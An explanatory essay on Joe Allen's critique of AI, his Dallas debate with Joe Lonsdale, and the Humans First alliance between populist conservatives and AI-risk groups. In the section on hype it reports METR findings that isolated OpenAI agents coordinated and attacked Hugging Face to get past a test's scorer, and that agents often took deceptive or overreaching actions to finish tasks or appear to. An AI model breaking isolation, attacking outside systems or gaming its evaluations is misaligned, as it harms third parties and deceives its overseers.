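Allen worries most about dependence in children. In Dallas he said that technology was "deranging" them and that education was falling into the hands of the companies that sell AI tutors. He told the audience to imagine that a chatbot was a person working for a corporation, whispering to a child to kill himself, and asked if the authorities wouldn't charge that person. It's a good question, and American parents have already sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. He weakened it by adding a second example, in which the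 person whispers to a wife that her husband should earn more and that another man would be better. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’* points out that this isn't a crime when a human does it.

Allen accused Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI of using data centres to train replacements for American workers. Gizmodo's writer, who is otherwise scathing about him, thinks he is partly right. A financial expert at JPMorgan had told CNBC that wages are stagnant partly because bosses can now threaten to replace people with AI. That threat can hold down pay even where AI couldn't do the job, as long as workers believe it could.

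Surveillance can work with even less capable technology. An assistant that reads every message its owner sends can be useful to an advertiser or a police force without understanding the messages very well. Allen told the Dallas audience that the White House's pictures of robot dogs and robot soldiers might be aimed at Iranians or Russians for now, but Americans could reasonably suspect they "will not always be pointed outward".

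These harms are easier to check than a prediction about superintelligence, and some are already happening. They also need different remedies. A law on chatbots for children and a ban on superintelligence would each leave the other problem unaddressed.

### Has the hype outstripped the reality?

In 2024 Allen expected that, as with all technologies, "the hype will outstrip the reality". On what AI can do, this has aged badly.

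METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 14.5 hours by February 2026. The figure is very noisy, according to the post, but it still made a recent prediction by the researcher Ajeya Cotra look too cautious. She had predicted that models would reach 24 hours only at the end of 2026.

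METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a more alarming example. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate during a hacking test. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

After his 2024 sentence about hype, Allen said AI would probably be annoying and "outright destructive in ways no one could anticipate". That prediction has held up much better. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked another company to get past this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

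None of this settles the argument between Allen and the doomers. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to. But METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July attack fits the same pattern, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. This gives Allen's doubts some support, but not much, because the doomers' prediction concerns far more capable machines.

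The deadline for Altman's own prediction has not yet passed. By early December 2026, about 800 days had gone by since he made it, and 3,000 days would end in late 2032. Allen was right that the phrase gave Altman plenty of leeway. But anyone who took it in 2024 as a sign that AI was mostly talk would have been badly unprepared for AI in 2026.

### Should people resist a smarter machine?

In a 2026 lecture at Georgia Tech, Allen said that people should resist even machines that are smarter than they are. This is a claim about what people ought to do, so benchmark scores can't confirm or refute it. "Faith-Based Futurism" left out the hopeful outcome, in which a superintelligence is benevolent. Allen's claim covers that case too, and he would still want people to refuse its rule.

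Allen is right that being clever doesn't entitle anyone to be in charge. Most people would not let a brilliant neighbour choose their spouse or cast their vote, even if the neighbour would choose better, and it is hard to see why a brilliant machine should have a stronger claim. Atheists can accept this as easily as Christians can.

The difference between resisting a machine by refusing to obey it and by refusing to use it matters, though. A patient who rejects a more accurate diagnosis because a computer made it preserves no worthwhile freedom and may die as a result. Allen doesn't go that far with medical implants, since he accepts that they help paralysed patients. In *Dark Aeon* he says the real conflict is between people who say yes to "a man-machine merger" and people who say no. That division leaves out a large group in the middle who would accept the diagnosis but decline the implant.

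The forecasts still matter for timing. If advanced AI will outdo humans at persuasion and military strategy, as the book says, then people who wait until it exists may be unable to resist it. Someone who accepts Allen's principle has reason to act now if they expect superintelligence in 2030, but can worry about chatbots first if they think it will never be built.

### The debate with Lonsdale

In Dallas, Allen described what the technology was doing to children and relationships, and said that "we don't buy the sales pitch anymore". Lonsdale replied that frontier technologies such as the railroads and the 747 had made America rich, and that AI was another of them. He spent the evening on this argument rather than on whether machines might one day rule people. It is a serious argument, and a list of harms does not answer it.

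Lonsdale's examples support Allen more than either man seems to have noticed, because a person could accept everything Lonsdale said about growth and still want new machines inspected. Americans got the benefits of railroads and airliners along with a lot of government regulation. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 because farmers and merchants were furious about railroad rates, and federal regulators had to certify the Boeing 747 before it could carry paying passengers.

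Lonsdale did worse when he tried to explain away the opposition. He compared complaints about AI to "Black Lives Matter hysteria". According to Smith, Allen noted that the claim about Chinese "psyops" rested partly on a report posted on X about 200 accounts that few people had seen. When Lonsdale called the fear of surveillance a "psyop from the left", Allen brought up *The Conversation*, Francis Ford Coppola's 1974 film about a professional eavesdropper. Lonsdale also said that as a founder of Palantir he was "obsessed with civil liberties". Judging by the applause on a recording, Gizmodo's writer thought the crowd was fairly evenly split at the start and favoured Allen by the end.

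Allen wants the government to restrain the AI companies, even though he fears that it will turn its robots on Americans and thinks it abused its powers during the pandemic. He could fairly answer that a law limiting what companies build would not give the government any robots. But the government would still have to be willing to pass such a law. The day after the debate, reporters asked Trump whether he shared the AI researchers' concerns. "No, I don't have any," he said, and added that the danger was losing to China.

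Earlier on the day of the debate, at the same event, the right-wing writer Curtis Yarvin dismissed Silicon Valley's engineers as "high on their own supply". Allen might have said something similar in 2024, but by September 2026 he was citing the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI systems had "already broken out" and were "out of control".

### "Algorithmic immigrants"

Allen used the phrase "algorithmic immigrant" five times that evening, by Gizmodo's count. He called the arrival of these immigrants "the greater replacement", repeating his book's pun on the racist "great replacement" conspiracy theory. He said they would take people's jobs or watch over their shoulders "like some Han Chinese in a Tibetan kitchen". Presumably he meant the Chinese state's surveillance of Tibetans, but he named an ethnic group instead of a government.

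When Lonsdale asked what he really had against data centres, Allen asked in return why someone might not want a mosque nearby. He answered that "the people in there aren't like me" and don't want the same future. He then described the data centre as an incubator for immigrants of another kind.

Gizmodo's writer calls these examples "extremely racist" and sees the phrase as an attempt to fit opposition to AI into Trump's hostility to foreigners. The article includes no reply from Allen, who might say that he was describing how his audience feels or that his target was software. Neither defence works for the mosque example, because the comparison persuades only listeners who already see Muslim neighbours as a threat, and Allen gave "aren't like me" as reason enough to keep them out.

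The immigrant comparison also describes AI poorly. Immigrants are people who decide to move and have their own rights and interests, whereas an AI system belongs to a company that decides where to run it and what to use it for. If people think of a data centre as full of immigrants, they will naturally be angry with the immigrants, but Allen's complaint has always been about the owners. His question about the whispering chatbot also treats software as a person, but as an employee, so the blame falls on the employer.

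Allen also doesn't need the comparison to win people over. Torres, writing from the left, shares his fear that machines will replace humans. According to a Gallup poll cited by Gizmodo, more Americans would rather have a nuclear power plant in their community than an AI data centre. Muslims living near a proposed data centre have as much reason as anyone to complain that nobody consulted them. In 2023 Allen listed the mosque among the places where a person might go to find something higher than the machine.

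## How did Allen come to work with AI-risk advocates, and who objects?

By May 2025 Allen was summing up his beliefs about AI as "Humans First". He helped to start a campaign group that took that name, working alongside AI-risk advocates even though he considers their predictions exaggerated. One of their research organisations lent the group money. By May 2026 the group had toured the country and split along party lines, and Allen had left it.

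### A fight over state laws

Before the two sides formed a group, they both opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering in the summer of 2025. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Bannon telling the Wall Street Journal that Congress couldn't let "these tech bros" go without regulation for a decade. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed removing the ban from the bill, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to one.

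That vote gave anyone who wanted AI regulated a good reason to look for allies on the populist right. The dispute continued when Trump then tried to block state AI laws by executive order, as Spitfire News notes. In January 2026 Allen and Bannon publicly opposed any federal override of those laws.

MIT professor Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from AI. He took his warnings to *War Room*, and on 22 October 2025 his institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a text that a populist could sign. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable.

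The first condition addresses the doomers' main concern, and the second is close to Allen's complaint that nobody consulted the public. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter names Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck among the media figures who signed. It doesn't name Allen, though he may still be one of the 71,390 signers.

### What each side brought

In 2025 Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does technical and policy research and has a lobbying arm. Allen told Transformer that they began discussing the creation of Humans First that summer. He brought the slogan and an audience. Most of the discussion about regulation had come from researchers and advocacy groups, so he wanted a movement that would include both his *War Room* viewers and disaffected liberals.

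CAIS provided the group with staff and a start-up loan. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California in January 2026. CAIS did not respond to Transformer's requests for comment. Its policy lead, Jason Hausenloy, speaking for himself, had said earlier that "we don't want the elite to go and make all these decisions", which resembles the language of Allen's own speeches. There was also a more practical reason for the alliance, since Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and a safety campaign with only progressive allies would have struggled to be heard.

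CAIS staff also asked around for someone who could organise conservatives. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer. She had founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Kremer led the right-wing half of Humans First, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left-wing half.

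Accounts of Allen's role differ. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls him a co-founder whom the group later "rebranded" as a senior fellow. The Verge corrected one of its articles to say "senior fellow", while Spitfire News called him an organiser. Allen's name does not appear in accounts of the incorporation, but the slogan was his and he took part in the early talks, so "co-founder" fairly describes what he did.

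### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

While CAIS was setting up Humans First, Tegmark was assembling a wider coalition. He invited Allen to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to a larger one in New Orleans, according to Nguyen's 2026 Verge article, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. About 90 people, including church leaders and union representatives, gathered in a Marriott hotel, and none knew who else was coming until they walked into the room.

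The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry because one of them had noticed that corporate interests tend to take over such events. Allen was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed. Every position won the approval of at least 94% of those present, though this is less impressive given that the organisers had chosen the guests.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which resulted from the New Orleans meeting, was released on 4 March 2026. It dates the meeting to 26–28 January and lists 33 principles under five headings, though Dawn reported 34. It would prohibit superintelligence until the two conditions in the October statement are met. It would also require powerful systems to have an off-switch and bar companies from building AI that copies itself, improves itself autonomously or resists being shut down.

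The declaration also calls for companies to test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts. Companies would be liable for defects, and their executives could face criminal penalties for prohibited products aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. The declaration opposes government bailouts for AI companies and legal personhood for AI.

Some of the declaration is close to *Dark Aeon*. The preamble warns of an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself", and the document ends with a link to Altman's blog post "The Merge", presumably as an example. A principle against "enfeeblement" is a mild version of Allen's inverse singularity. But the declaration does not mention false gods or machine priests, and it mentions religion only to protect it. Without his theology, Allen's complaints about consent and dependence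 could go into a text that atheists would sign.

Allen is on the list of endorsers that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), with Humans First as his affiliation. The group also signed separately. He told Nguyen that most people, whatever their party, would oppose poison in the water supply, and he thought AI was similar. He also mentioned agreement that AI alone should not control autonomous lethal weapons. The published text is narrower and mentions only weapons of mass destruction.

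The Future of Life Institute has since counted 908 individual signers and 313 organisations. One of the signers it displays most prominently is Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, whose hope for an AI that remembers everything about its user had alarmed Allen in 2024. Signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, which may explain how both men could sign.

### A church hall in Manhattan

Humans First launched publicly in March 2026 and held at least nine town halls that month, starting in Florida. It asked politicians to pledge not to take money from "Big AI", which it defined as 11 companies and their largest investors. More than fifty people came to a meeting in a church on Manhattan's Upper West Side. The audience seemed to lean liberal, and all three organisers who spoke had left-wing backgrounds. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak.

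Spitfire News's reporter enjoyed the evening but doubted that progressives should help pass laws that Trump's administration or Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, would enforce. Humans First was supporting DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would stop children from opening accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's permission. Companies would probably have to check every user's age to enforce the rule, so adults might have to upload identity documents. Nearly everyone in the church had raised a hand to say they worried about mass surveillance.

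When the reporter asked Allen about the backlash to age checks, he dismissed it as bullshit. That is a strange answer from someone who warns that AI companies will keep detailed records of their customers' lives. A database of identity documents is also a detailed record, and thieves have already stolen such data. Allen could still argue that protecting children is worth the risk to privacy.

Some progressives objected to the allies themselves. Before a protest in New Jersey in July, several wrote to the local organiser that they feared Humans First stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. Allen had left by then, but his remarks about mosques in Dallas two months later are unlikely to have reassured them.

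The bipartisan version of the group ended a month after the Manhattan meeting. In April the group announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer as chair. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original plan was a great idea in theory, but the left and the right use different words and work in different ways. In Transformer's view, attacks from people Trump listens to, including Andreessen and Sacks, also played a significant part. Both explanations are plausible, since a conservative group that shared an office with Democrats would have found those attacks harder to answer.

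The left-wing half was to become a separate organisation, and McCoy, who had led it, left during the process. Allen, who had spent five years on Steve Bannon's programme, quit over the split because the remaining group of Trump supporters had become too partisan for him. He conceded that nonpartisanship might be "a pipe dream", but said he had "never been too shy about hitting the pipe".

Humans First did its best-known work without him. In May it organised the letter from Trump's allies about testing and approving powerful models. On 18 July it staged a national day of protest against data centres, and it planned a bus tour for September. Some AI-risk advocates stayed involved. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the signatories of the May letter.

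### Was Humans First a front?

Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, made the most detailed attack on the group. He called Humans First "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists had built to sell AI regulation to conservatives. He pointed out that the men who incorporated it worked at CAIS. CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Schachtel, the group's website did not mention its founders, and its early Instagram posts showed almost only staff from organisations aligned with effective altruism.

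Much of the factual part holds up. Transformer reports that the grants to CAIS totalled more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. In the summer of 2026, Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the CAIS loan, and she would not say how large it was. The declaration's list of endorsers also gives CAIS as the affiliation of Jeremy Ornstein, whom the Washington Examiner names as an organiser of the Manhattan meeting. CAIS was therefore still close to the group's daily work when the public first heard of the group.

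It doesn't follow that the conservatives were pretending or had been fooled. Allen was attacking transhumanists in The Federalist in 2021, long before he met anyone from CAIS. Schachtel himself allows that Bannon's and Beck's distrust of AI may be genuine, though he says the organisers "harvested" it. The group's origins were not much of a secret either. When Spitfire News asked in March where the money came from, an organiser said CAIS had incubated the group.

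Schachtel's weakest claim is that the real aim is censorship. The declaration says that AI must not curtail freedom of speech, and the May letter was about bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and market manipulation. The demand to test chatbots for "other known harms" is vague, and a hostile regulator could stretch it to cover political opinions. But Schachtel gives no example of Humans First asking for that.

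He also has a stake in the dispute. Transformer identifies him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Sacks backs the group and that it planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* quotes Sacks dismissing Humans First as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". The Dossier uses the same phrase about effective altruists' plans for AI regulation.

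Sacks had been making a broader version of the charge since at least November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his claim that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap is large, but the poll cannot show that grants caused it, since Americans might also have formed their opinions by using AI or by listening to the people who sell it.

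Transformer, which has published the fullest account of the affair, discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also a major funder of CAIS. This is a possible conflict of interest, although Transformer did report the unpaid loan and Kremer's refusal to say how large it was.

Other conservatives focused on the group's left-wing staff. Berrien's Daily Wire article, *Fake MAGA?*, reported that Humans First used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. One Humans First organiser had come from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and another had worked to turn out voters for Kamala Harris. These ties are roughly what one would expect of a group that had a left-wing half until April, but they are harder to reconcile with the claim that Humans First was now purely conservative.

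Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given money to CAIS for several years, that she didn't know him, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. "Several years" is an exaggeration if the grants continued until early 2024. The group may have been formally independent, but CAIS had looked for a conservative to help lead it and was still waiting to be repaid.

The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* offered a better defence. It argued that even on Schachtel's account, a few effective altruists had started a group to involve conservatives and then handed it over to them, which "sounds like coalition-building, not deceit". That seems right about the alliance as a whole. But Schachtel began publishing his accusations in March, before the handover, so the handover is poor evidence of what the founders originally intended.

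Allen came closest to answering in a comment to Nguyen about the declaration. He said that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement", whatever money or media they have. He may be right about a movement, but money and staff can produce an organisation, and CAIS had just supplied both. In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) announced that the Future of Life Institute would spend up to $8 million on advertisements.

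Critics on the left suspect CAIS of protecting the AI industry, while other opponents think it is trying to stifle the industry. Spitfire News recalled a Politico report in which some critics on the left called such groups a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies, which might welcome rules that suit them. CAIS disputed this.

### Has the alliance changed any policy?

The coalition can point to a February 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute, in which 73% of Trump voters preferred an approach that keeps humans in charge of AI to one with fast progress and few rules. The wording helped, because the first option also promised to protect children and privacy, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide margin.

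It is harder to find a law that the alliance has changed. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote came before Humans First existed, and Bannon had joined that fight without its help. In Florida, the state senate passed the AI Bill of Rights, but the house speaker refused to hold a vote, and Kremer led a group to his office to demand one. DeSantis did tell state agencies in March to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This is a small but real result for an AI-risk organisation in a Republican state, though nothing connects it to Allen.

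The White House was already weighing tighter rules when it received the May letter, as Axios reported at the time. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval of models. Nobody has shown a link between the letter and the administration's export controls.

On 15 September 2026 Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, spoke at a "Pro-Human" gathering in Washington. They agreed about the danger but favored different remedies. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred an executive order from Trump. The article found "little sign of any imminent action" from Congress or Trump.

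Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). But CAIS had sought out Allen and Kremer because it needed Republicans, and Bannon's plan depended on Trump, who had told reporters five days before the gathering that he had no concerns.
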